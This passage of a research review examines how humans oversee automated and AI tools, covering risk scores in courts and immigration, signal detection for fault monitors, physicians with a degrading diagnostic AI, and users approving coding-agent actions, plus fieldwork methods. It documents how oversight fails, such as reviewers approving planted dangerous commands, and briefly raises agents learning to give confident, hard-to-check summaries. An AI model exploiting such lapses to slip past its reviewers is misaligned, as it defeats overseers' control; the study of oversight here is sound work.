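Dyevre and Shahvaroughi base their conclusion on high override rates, the lack of a significant effect in Dane County, and the fading influence in Virginia. These findings are good evidence that judges don't simply follow the score's recommendation. But a judge can override a third of recommendations and still follow many wrong ones, and the Maryland study suggests that judges sometimes do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite that study as evidence that numbers sway judges in general, but they don't cite it in their discussion of automated advice.

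An average effect of zero can also conceal over-reliance in some cases and under-reliance in others, just as reviewers with very different habits could all reach 81% accuracy in the earlier worked example. This may have happened in Dane County. The judge imposed cash bail more often when the system recommended it and less often when it didn't, so the overall rate hardly changed. Among defendants for whom the system recommended cash bail, showing the judge the recommendation led to roughly 28 extra cases of cash bail. Each of those 28 defendants either would have misbehaved on a signature bond or received cash bail needlessly. Only 18% of all defendants in the trial missed a court date and 25% committed a new crime, so although the 28 were probably riskier than average, some of them very likely received cash bail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues separately analysed the cases in which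 the system recommended cash bail and again found no significant change in errors, but a trial of this size could easily miss a change in so few decisions.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. Teams with the score investigated both groups at comparable rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

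The available evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's. US judges don't defer to risk scores wholesale, and in at least one city they would have made fewer mistakes by deferring more. Nobody has measured how often judges abandon a correct decision because of a wrong score.

### Officials who are not US judges

Judges are unusually free to disagree with a recommendation. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, who have much less freedom to do so. Until 2017, the agency's risk assessment tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. The agency then stopped it from recommending release. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

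The change was sudden, so a shift in whom the agency arrested is unlikely to explain it. Unless about half of the earlier releases were mistakes, officers were now detaining people they would have rightly released before. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may be the reason. They may have doubted the tool but followed it anyway, in which case training them to spot its errors would not have helped much.

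The evidence on the child-protection workers, who were also not judges, is more encouraging. But the Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed and could still look up the original records. The Colorado teams discussed each case together and had been trained with examples of when a score should not decide the matter. A benefits office can't expect the same results if its caseworkers work alone, have never assessed a claim without a score and need permission to override one. The research on judges is overwhelmingly American and covers only a few tools, most of them simple points systems, so it offers little guidance on how judges in other countries would respond to more complex tools.

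## Testing people who monitor automated systems for faults

A judge with a risk score still decides each case. Many reviewers instead watch an automated system do the work and step in when it goes wrong. Suppose the benefits office lets its system renew several hundred claims a day and asks one officer to check the list for mistakes. Nearly every renewal is correct. The officer can misjudge a renewal, as a caseworker can, but can also fail to look at it properly.

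Two effects make monitoring automated systems for faults hard. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals as they keep watching for them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models that borrows the idea from research on human monitoring, calls the decline well documented. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Shorter shifts may reduce the vigilance decrement, but they don't make faults more common.

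### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell faults from normal outputs from how ready they are to report one. It uses two rates:

Hit rate = faults reported ÷ all faults

False-alarm rate = normal outputs reported as faults ÷ all normal outputs

Suppose the officer checks 1,000 renewals, 20 of them faulty, with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

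| | Faulty renewals (20) | Correct renewals (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer reports a fault | 10 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Officer reports nothing | 10 misses | 931 correct passes |

Only 10 of the 59 reports are right, a precision of 17%. The officer judges 94% of the renewals correctly, but someone who passed the whole list without looking would score 98%.

The theory assumes that every output strikes the officer as more or less suspicious, and that the officer reports anything above some cut-off. If the suspicion aroused by normal and by faulty outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, then:

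Sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. The officer's sensitivity is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645, and the criterion is 0.82. A sensitivity of 0 would mean the officer couldn't tell faulty renewals from correct ones. A positive criterion means the officer is reluctant to report faults.

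With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, the officer would catch about 16 of the 20 faults but also report about 200 correct renewals as faulty. A manager who tells staff to be more alert may get this result and mistake it for better judgement. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that changing the share of bags with a prohibited item alters screeners' response bias (their criterion) but not their detection performance. If so, people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare mainly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

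That can be sensible. An ideal observer who wanted to keep the total cost of errors down would set the criterion so that:

exp(sensitivity × criterion) = (normal outputs ÷ faulty outputs) ÷ (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

For the officer, the left side is 3.9 and there are 49 correct renewals for every faulty one, so the officer's criterion is ideal if a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the officer is far too reluctant to report faults. We therefore can't tell whether a 50% hit rate shows complacency without first deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

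### Why researchers insert test faults

To estimate the officer's miss rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need this many faults:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

At the natural rate of one fault in 50 renewals, the officer would have to check 4,800 renewals to encounter 96 faults. Someone else would have to establish the ground truth for all 4,800 to identify the faults the officer missed. Researchers therefore insert test faults, which are the monitoring equivalent of planted errors.

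Inserting faults until there are 96 in 960 renewals makes them five times as common as in ordinary work, so the officer may lower the criterion for reporting a fault and achieve a hit rate that would not hold up on the job. Sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty renewals from sound ones, should carry over better, provided the session is long enough to tire people as a normal shift would. Researchers can calculate sensitivity only if they also record false alarms, which many studies of missed faults don't report. Alternatively, as with planted errors, researchers can keep faults rare and spread them over many reviewers.

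### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor a system less well when its reliability never changes. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

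An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the same experiment, with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For each person in the constant group, the routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For people in the variable group, it alternated between those two levels. On average, the routine left both groups the same number of malfunctions to find.

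The groups did about equally well in the first block, but the variable group did significantly better in every block after that. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers turned the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

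The rarity of missed malfunctions doesn't explain this difference. Within the constant group, people whose system missed seven malfunctions per block did no better at finding them than people whose system missed two, although there were probably only about six people at each level. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a system and have no reason to revise it if the system's performance never varies.

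The researchers measured detections but not where people looked, so participants may have stopped checking the gauges or may have looked without taking in what they saw. Participants had also been told to focus on the other two tasks while supervising the routine. In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This supports the view that complacency depends on competing demands for attention, but it doesn't show that someone with nothing else to do would stay alert for a fault that occurs once a week.

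### Highly reliable aids

In the earlier example, whether the officer's reports reduce errors depends on what the office does with them. If the office reverses every renewal the officer reports, it corrects 10 faults but also overturns 49 correct decisions, so errors rise from 20 to 59. If it instead gives each reported renewal a second check, and that check is always right, errors fall to 10.

A reviewer with the final say is in the riskier position, because they report a fault by overriding the system. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants in two luggage-screening experiments had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. People working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Time pressure did not improve their overall performance,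 although earlier research had suggested that it might make people rely on an aid more.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, offers three explanations. Reviewers who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate the system's accuracy, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. The first explanation, which the article considers the most important, is plausible but hard to separate from the other two, because all three predict that people will override a good system too often.

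In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 participants a financial fraud task with a decision aid. They told some participants that the aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. Only people who believed the aid was 100% reliable followed it systematically. But in a yes-or-no task, overriding an aid improves accuracy only if the override is right more than half the time, so a person who can't tell which 10% of an aid's answers are wrong does best to follow all of them.

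One of the main reasons to have someone watch a system is to notice when it breaks, and average accuracy under normal conditions doesn't measure this. An office that looks only at that measure might conclude that it should remove the reviewer, and on average accuracy alone it would often be right.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI system failing. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Its 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They heard each recording and saw it as a graph. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its recommendations worse in each block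 of ten:

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.3% |

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the participants who answered first did worse (52.1%, against 64.6%).

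Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. The second figure may be too high, because people who are asked directly about a change can report one they hadn't noticed.

In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues paired each sound with a graph from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors. The mismatch probably didn't make the heart sounds much harder to classify, because the people who answered before getting advice had the same mismatched material, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly across the four blocks. But it may still have made people less sure of themselves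 and so readier to accept the AI's answer.

The unaided answers also count against fatigue as the main explanation, because the participants who answered first stayed about as accurate as before. They nevertheless grew less confident in their own classifications. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that some participants mistakenly doubted themselves rather than the system.

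The AI was wrong on 20 of the 40 recordings, so this was not a test of vigilance for rare faults. The high error rate makes the 12.5% figure more striking. But participants got no feedback on whether an answer had been right, and the whole decline took place within 40 recordings. Physicians in a hospital would sometimes learn the outcome, though often much later and after seeing many other patients.

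Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The participants failed the first standard in block 1 and the second in the other three blocks. The researchers suggest that hospitals and manufacturers also watch for malfunctions centrally, for example by tracking shifts in how common a diagnosis is. Similarly, an office could track the share of claims its system approves each week. A sudden jump would be obvious even if no individual decision looked odd.

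### Whether monitoring erodes skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle the cases the system can't. Without the routine work, those people lose the practice they need for the difficult cases. The benefits officer may have assessed claims for ten years before the system arrived, but a successor who has only watched the list would be less able to recognize a wrong renewal.

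In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because approving an agent's actions takes expertise, attention and an understanding of what the agent is doing, and all three weaken with prolonged use. They add that developers may then train agents on the approvals of tired reviewers. That would reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are harder to check properly.

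Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user must authorise while the work is under way. They also reject the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, arguing that using these requires the same attention and judgement that reviewers are losing, and that no interface can make up for sessions that are too long.

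Both replies are reasonable, but the evidence for lasting skill loss in overseers is thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is developers' own accounts or research on other activities, such as measurements of brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated, and found no lasting drop in performance when manual control returned. Ten minutes is far too short for a skill to fade, so this doesn't refute Bainbridge, but it does suggest that regular spells of unaided work, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, needn't be disruptive. To measure skill loss directly, researchers would have to test reviewers without the system before they started monitoring it and again months later, and compare them with colleagues who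 had kept doing the work by hand.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Coding agents provide the most data on how people supervise agents. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each action. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's figures from early 2026, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Experienced users seem to have moved from judging each action to watching the work and stepping in, which is the kind of task Parasuraman and colleagues studied.

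Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve actions without reading the requests.

An approval rate alone can't show how well users catch dangerous requests. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user rejects 30. The approval rate is 97%, but the 30 rejections could include all of the dangerous requests or none of them. A higher rejection rate for plans than for individual commands doesn't settle the matter either, because people can reject a plan merely because they prefer another, whereas most individual commands give them nothing to object to. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or users may have learned which requests are harmless. *Let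 the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

Anthropic also ran a test that does measure the hit rate. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

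Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is so low that some of the same behaviour very likely occurs in real work.

The fall in the hit rate over the session, from 17% to 5%, is harder to interpret. If Anthropic didn't randomise when the dangerous command appeared, testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. If that rate had fallen from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, sensitivity (d′) would have stayed at about 0.93. Testers would have become more reluctant to refuse anything, but no worse at recognising danger. In either case, the decline happened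 within a single session, which is too fast for the skill loss that Bainbridge described.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). Some failures of oversight therefore have little to do with attention, since even a careful user can't judge a command whose effects are hidden inside a script. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is.

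More detailed records of behaviour don't necessarily solve the measurement problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements, heart activity and mouse and keyboard use of 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed its checks, or passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and felt highly confident anyway. Some did check the code, but with generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of the defect and misread it, so a log would have shown these people working hard even though they missed the defect.

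This is a problem for two of the warning signs Mitchell and colleagues propose, shorter review times and fewer overrides. A reviewer can spend a long time on the wrong check, and an experienced one can be quick for good reasons. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output, which is more informative because a missed error is direct evidence of a lapse. They warn that employers could turn any such monitoring into surveillance, and that staff may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

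Testing also can't make an impossible workload manageable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered supervising agents demanding even when their workload had fallen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action in long and complex tasks, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. If an office adopts this approach, its reviewers will see fewer requests, and a larger share should deserve refusal. The approval rate would then probably fall even if the reviewers were no better at spotting dangerous actions.

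## Doing fieldwork in an organisation that uses an AI tool

A log of approvals or opened files covers only what reviewers do inside the AI tool. Researchers who want to know what else goes into a decision can sit with reviewers while they work. This is ethnography, the prolonged observation of people in their ordinary setting, usually combined with interviews and documents. It is a poor way to measure how often AI errors cause mistakes, because researchers don't control when the AI makes errors, but it can uncover behaviour that an experiment's designer wouldn't have thought to include.

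Users sometimes check AI output in ways the tool doesn't log. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports that staff of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria said they checked AI output against Google, legislation and government reports. A researcher who had only the tool's logs might conclude that these people accepted whatever it produced.

Workarounds are also easy to miss. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's account of a university project meant to let staff ask questions about a spending log through Microsoft Copilot. The log was too long for Copilot, so the insider wrote a script that summarised the data first. Anyone checking Copilot's answers would need to know about the script, which was outside the university's official systems. The account also describes pressure from superiors, including a manager who publicly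 questioned the insider's job title, though it gives only one side of that dispute.

Organisations also differ in what they accept as a check. Respondents in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) expected a person to answer for AI-assisted work and did not count running it through a second AI model as a check, though another organisation might. A fieldworker also can't establish what people did from documents alone. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) reports that some workers add mistakes to AI-written text to make it look human, and that AI-generated meeting notes can leave out tasks assigned in the meeting.

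### Radiologists with three AI tools

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied a large US teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they observed work in three departments for more than 500 hours over ten months and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. The study covered 40 radiologists. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them short conversations during work, and collected medical notes, vendors' documents and regulatory filings.

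In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion and then clicked to see the AI's, so a usage log would have looked much the same in each. But as the researchers coded their notes, they found that some radiologists were "pausing to consider AI results" while others were "quickly disregarding" them.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Detailed CT scans, viewable in thin slices | Mammograms, patient history, sometimes other scans | One hand X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
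| Main worry before seeing the AI's result | Missing a nodule | Whether an abnormality is malignant | Few worries |
| AI's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspicious spots | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigate, often revise the diagnosis | Glance at the spot and dismiss it | Look at the same images again and keep the first answer |

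The AI disagreed with the radiologist in most cases, and none of the tools gave reasons, so using them increased the radiologists' uncertainty, when a second opinion would normally reduce it. Radiologists can ask a colleague who disagrees to explain, but here they couldn't tell whether the AI had found something they had missed or had reacted to harmless tissue. One breast radiologist saw that the tool had marked some calcifications (flecks of calcium) and ignored others that looked identical. The bone-age radiologists, whose textbook gave ages in whole years, couldn't understand how the tool had reached "11 years 8 months".

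Only the chest radiologists regularly worked through these disagreements. They zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". One radiologist examined three marks in places he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Radiologists who questioned the AI's marks in this way ended up more confident, even when they overruled the AI.

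Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the AI reduced radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The chest radiologists feared missing nodules, and the tool sometimes found ones they had missed. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day, spent less than three minutes on each, and thought the tool flagged far too much. The bone-age radiologists could only look at the same X-ray again. Accuracy, attitudes and seniority don't explain the difference. Published studies reported high accuracy for all three tools, attitudes towards AI were similar in every department, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

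All of this is plausible, but three departments are too few to show which factor mattered most. The paper's interpretation of the other two departments is less convincing. It describes their radiologists as mostly "blindly accepting" or blindly ignoring the AI, and calls this close to automation. But in nearly all the cases it recounts from these departments, the radiologists ignored the AI. A radiologist who ignores the AI makes the diagnosis alone, which is the opposite of automation, so these departments may, if anything, have relied on the AI too little.

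### Negotiating access and choosing where to watch

A manager can give a researcher access but can't consent on behalf of the staff, so the researcher should ask each reviewer separately and accept a refusal without reporting it. Before the first visit, both sides should agree in writing that managers won't see the field notes or anything else that identifies a reviewer, and that staff will get the findings at the same time as managers. In a team of four, even a comment like "one caseworker never opens the letters" may identify someone. The agreement should also cover what the researcher will do if they see serious harm, such as a claimant wrongly losing benefits, because they shouldn't promise complete secrecy in such cases.

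Managers will still ask how particular people are doing. If the researcher answers even once, staff will reasonably treat them as an inspector.

It helps to choose sites that differ in one useful respect. Suppose two benefits offices use the same fraud score, but only one requires a supervisor's signature for an override. If caseworkers in that office more often follow scores they say they doubt, the signature requirement is a likely reason. If that office also has twice the caseload, it will be hard to tell the two influences apart, as at Urbanside. Researchers can also compare shifts, such as a quiet morning and the last day of the month.

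Breakdowns are also worth watching. When the lung tool failed to load one afternoon, a chest radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and set the case aside in the meantime. Her reluctance to finish without the AI is probably better evidence of her reliance on it than a questionnaire would be.

Fieldwork has no fixed sample size. The usual rule, which Christin (2020) describes in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, is to seek out people and cases that vary as much as possible on the question being studied, and to stop when the same situations and remarks keep recurring.

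### Recording and coding what reviewers do

For each output a reviewer deals with, the researcher records what was on the screen, what else the reviewer consulted, how long it took, what anyone said and what the reviewer entered. Descriptions should come before interpretations. "Opened the letter for two seconds" is more useful than "didn't really read the letter", because someone else can interpret it differently. Here is an invented note from the benefits office, where R. is the caseworker:

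> At 10.40, R. starts a case with a score of 82 and a red banner. R. opens the bank statement, stops at a £3,100 deposit and says, "That'll be what it's cross about." R. finds the insurer's letter, phones a colleague to ask whether a payout like this counts as income, then overrides the score and types "deposit explained". This takes 11 minutes. At 10.52, R. starts a case with a score of 77 and a red banner. R. scrolls through the statement, says, "Can't see it myself, but it must have seen something," and opens an investigation. This takes 2 minutes. At 10.55, R. starts a case with a score of 12 and no banner. R. opens all four documents for a second or two each while telling a colleague about the weekend, then ticks "evidence reviewed" and approves the case. This takes 40 seconds. Afterwards, R. says, "It won't let you close it till you've opened them."

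Coding means attaching labels to passages so that the researcher can compare them across the notes. Three codes fit this one:

| Code | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The reviewer looks at evidence in a way that could change the decision | 10.40: the letter and the phone call led to an override |
| Deferring | The reviewer adopts the output in place of their own view, or without forming one | 10.52: R. found no problem but followed the score |
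| Going through the motions | The reviewer performs the steps of a check in a way that could hardly change the decision | 10.55: R. opened the documents because the software required it |

The software's log would show four opened documents for the 10.55 claim and two for the 10.40 claim, with no record of the phone call. Counting opened documents would therefore suggest that R. checked the 10.55 claim most thoroughly, when R. barely looked at it.

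The codes describe what R. did and don't establish whether R. was right. The score at 10.52 may have drawn on records that R. couldn't see, in which case deferring to it could have been sensible. The researcher should ask R. about the decision the same day, with the file open. "What would have made you close this one?" will get a better answer than "Do you trust the score?", particularly since the pilots in earlier research remembered cues that had never appeared and few of the data analysts mentioned the AI's influence.

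Training material and system logs help explain what the researcher saw. If the manual tells caseworkers to open every document but nobody has taught them what to look for, the 10.55 approval is partly a training problem. Logs also cover the days when no researcher was present.

Two people should code a sample of the notes separately. Suppose they agree on 48 of 60 encounters, or 80%, and each of them codes half as checking, 30% as deferring and 20% as going through the motions. They would agree on 38% by chance (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

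Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.68

This is well above chance, but the 12 disagreements are worth discussing, because disagreements usually mean that a code is vaguely defined. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, two of the researchers approved the codes, and what they call an "AI council" then applied them to every response. A team that codes field notes this way is itself reviewing AI output, so it should code a sample by hand before seeing the AI's codes.

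Once a pattern appears, the researcher should look for cases that contradict it. If R. seems to check claims only superficially whenever the score is low, a contradicting case would be a low-scoring claim that R. read closely. Perhaps all such claims came from claimants whose names R. recognised. The conclusion would then be narrower and more useful, because it would identify something other than the score that prompts R. to check carefully.

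Finally, the researcher takes the findings back to staff. R. might explain that the 10.55 claimant had applied the week before and that R. had read the same four documents then. The researcher would then change the code. But staff may prefer a flattering account, so the researcher checks their objections against the notes before accepting them.

### Think-aloud sessions

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they work. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such sessions with 15 researchers who were using AI to find and summarise literature and to develop ideas. The AI's uniformly confident tone made it hard for them to tell which outputs most needed checking. An observer who only watched the screen could easily have missed this difficulty.

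Thinking aloud can change the work, though. It slows people down, and a caseworker who has to say why they accept a score may look for a reason and find the insurer's letter. The session then acts as a kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice, so think-aloud sessions will probably make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

The risk is lower if participants only voice their thoughts and don't have to explain or justify them. They can practise on an unrelated task first, and the researcher should prompt them only to "keep talking". To test for an effect, researchers can give participants comparable closed files to work through in silence, then compare the times and decisions. Instead of having participants think aloud, researchers can record the screen and ask for a commentary afterwards, which leaves the work undisturbed but gives people a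 chance to tidy up their reasoning.

The radiologists at Urbanside often explained their reasoning aloud to the medical students and junior doctors they were teaching, so Lebovitz and colleagues got something close to a think-aloud record without asking for one. But people who are teaching tend to show how the job should be done, so the radiologists may have been more careful on those cases than when working alone.

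### Studying a system that cannot be seen directly

A researcher in the benefits office may never see how the fraud model works. Christin gives four reasons why such systems are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people can't read code, machine learning produces models that even experts can't interpret, and many systems are too big for anyone to understand.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver proposed a way round some of this in 2017. As Christin describes it, Seaver recommends "scavenging", or piecing together information from scattered places such as press releases, social media, off-the-record chats and conference corridors. Seaver also advises reading corporate material closely for signs of conflicting aims. *Paper vs. practice* took this approach in Dutch municipalities and the police, where public scandals over algorithms had made some organisations more reluctant to grant access.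 The four-year study combined observation and interviews with court hearings, public documents and conversations at the coffee machine.

Scavenging also helped at Urbanside. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published papers that the bone-age algorithm could produce a map of the areas of an X-ray that had most affected its result, a feature the hospital had not implemented. The radiologists were guessing whether the tool took the wrist bones into account, and a map might have shown them. The tool's opacity was therefore partly a result of how the hospital had set it up.

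Christin adds three strategies. Refraction means studying what changes when a system enters an existing workplace. In her fieldwork, some newsrooms dismissed reader-counting software as a source of "vanity metrics", while others welcomed the same kind of software as democratic feedback. Comparison means studying systems in different settings, as Christin and a colleague did in police departments and criminal courts. Triangulation means using the algorithms themselves to gather data. For a study of YouTube creators, she and a colleague used the platforms' recommendations to find people to interview. In the benefits office, a researcher could use the fraud system's ranking to pick claims to ask about, including low-ranked claims that caseworkers hardly discuss.

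Comparing two offices can show what caseworkers believe a score means and what they do with it, but it won't reveal how much weight the model gives to a £3,100 deposit, or whether that weight is justified. Christin therefore seems to go too far in arguing that comparison can shed light on a system's inner workings however opaque it is.

### Observer effects and inference from one site

People tend to work more carefully when someone is watching, so field notes probably overstate how much reviewers check. This makes the 10.55 approval more telling, because R. reviewed it only superficially even with a researcher in the next chair. Long fieldwork reduces the problem, since few people can keep up the extra care for months. The researcher can also compare logs from days with and without a visit. If caseworkers spend six minutes on a claim when watched and three when alone, the notes describe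 more careful work than usual.

A study of one site can't show how common a behaviour is elsewhere. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that Urbanside is a well-resourced hospital with world-leading experts and strict regulation, and suspect that poorer hospitals engage with AI even less. The technology has also improved since 2019. According to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, so dismissing its results could harm patients more than it did then. The mechanism is more likely to apply elsewhere than the proportions are. People with little time and no further evidence to examine have little reason to investigate an unexplained output, and a researcher in another organisation can check whether those conditions exist there.

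### Calling reliance excessive without ground truth

A researcher who watches a caseworker handle 200 claims with a system that errs in 5% of them will see about ten wrong outputs without knowing which ones. The researcher may note that the caseworker never opened some available evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias if the evidence contradicted the score. But the researcher can't tell from the notes how often the caseworker followed a wrong score. The same problem arose at Urbanside. In one breast case, the AI had not marked an area that worried a radiologist, and a second radiologist later judged the area benign. The AI may well have been right, but nobody could be sure without long-term follow-up of the patient.

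Ethnographers can reply that the standard of correctness is part of what they study. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers at Urbanside evaluated five AI tools. Published figures suggested that all five were highly accurate, but they all did badly in the hospital's own trials. For those trials, the managers had to decide what counted as the right answer. For bone age they averaged the opinions of two senior radiologists, for brain tumours they used one specialist's outlines, and for most breast images they used one radiologist's judgement. For a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency, they also changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", so flagging one as abnormal would no longer have counted as correct.

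The reply is strong for bone age, where no further test can settle a disagreement between experts. It is much weaker for cancer, which a biopsy can often confirm, or for payslips, which are either forged or genuine. A researcher can also study how an office defines an error and still count errors. With the office's agreement, the researcher could ask experienced investigators to decide a sample of claims from the field notes again, without seeing the score or the original decision. Where the investigators agree, their answer can serve as ground truth for judging the caseworker's reliance on the score. Where they disagree, the office has no settled idea of what an error is.

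## What fieldwork shows about how people use scores and alerts

Experiments with planted errors mostly find that people follow wrong advice. Field studies of risk scores mostly find people who ignore the score or argue with it. Four of the most detailed took place in courts, child-protection agencies and a police force:

| Setting | Fieldwork | What staff usually did with the output |
|---|---|---|
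| Criminal courts in five Pennsylvania counties | Interviews with 15 judges and seven officials | Ignored it |
| Child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | About 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with 13 workers, within two weeks | Overrode some scores and followed others against their own judgement |
| Child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado | Transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment | Formed a view first and kept to it |
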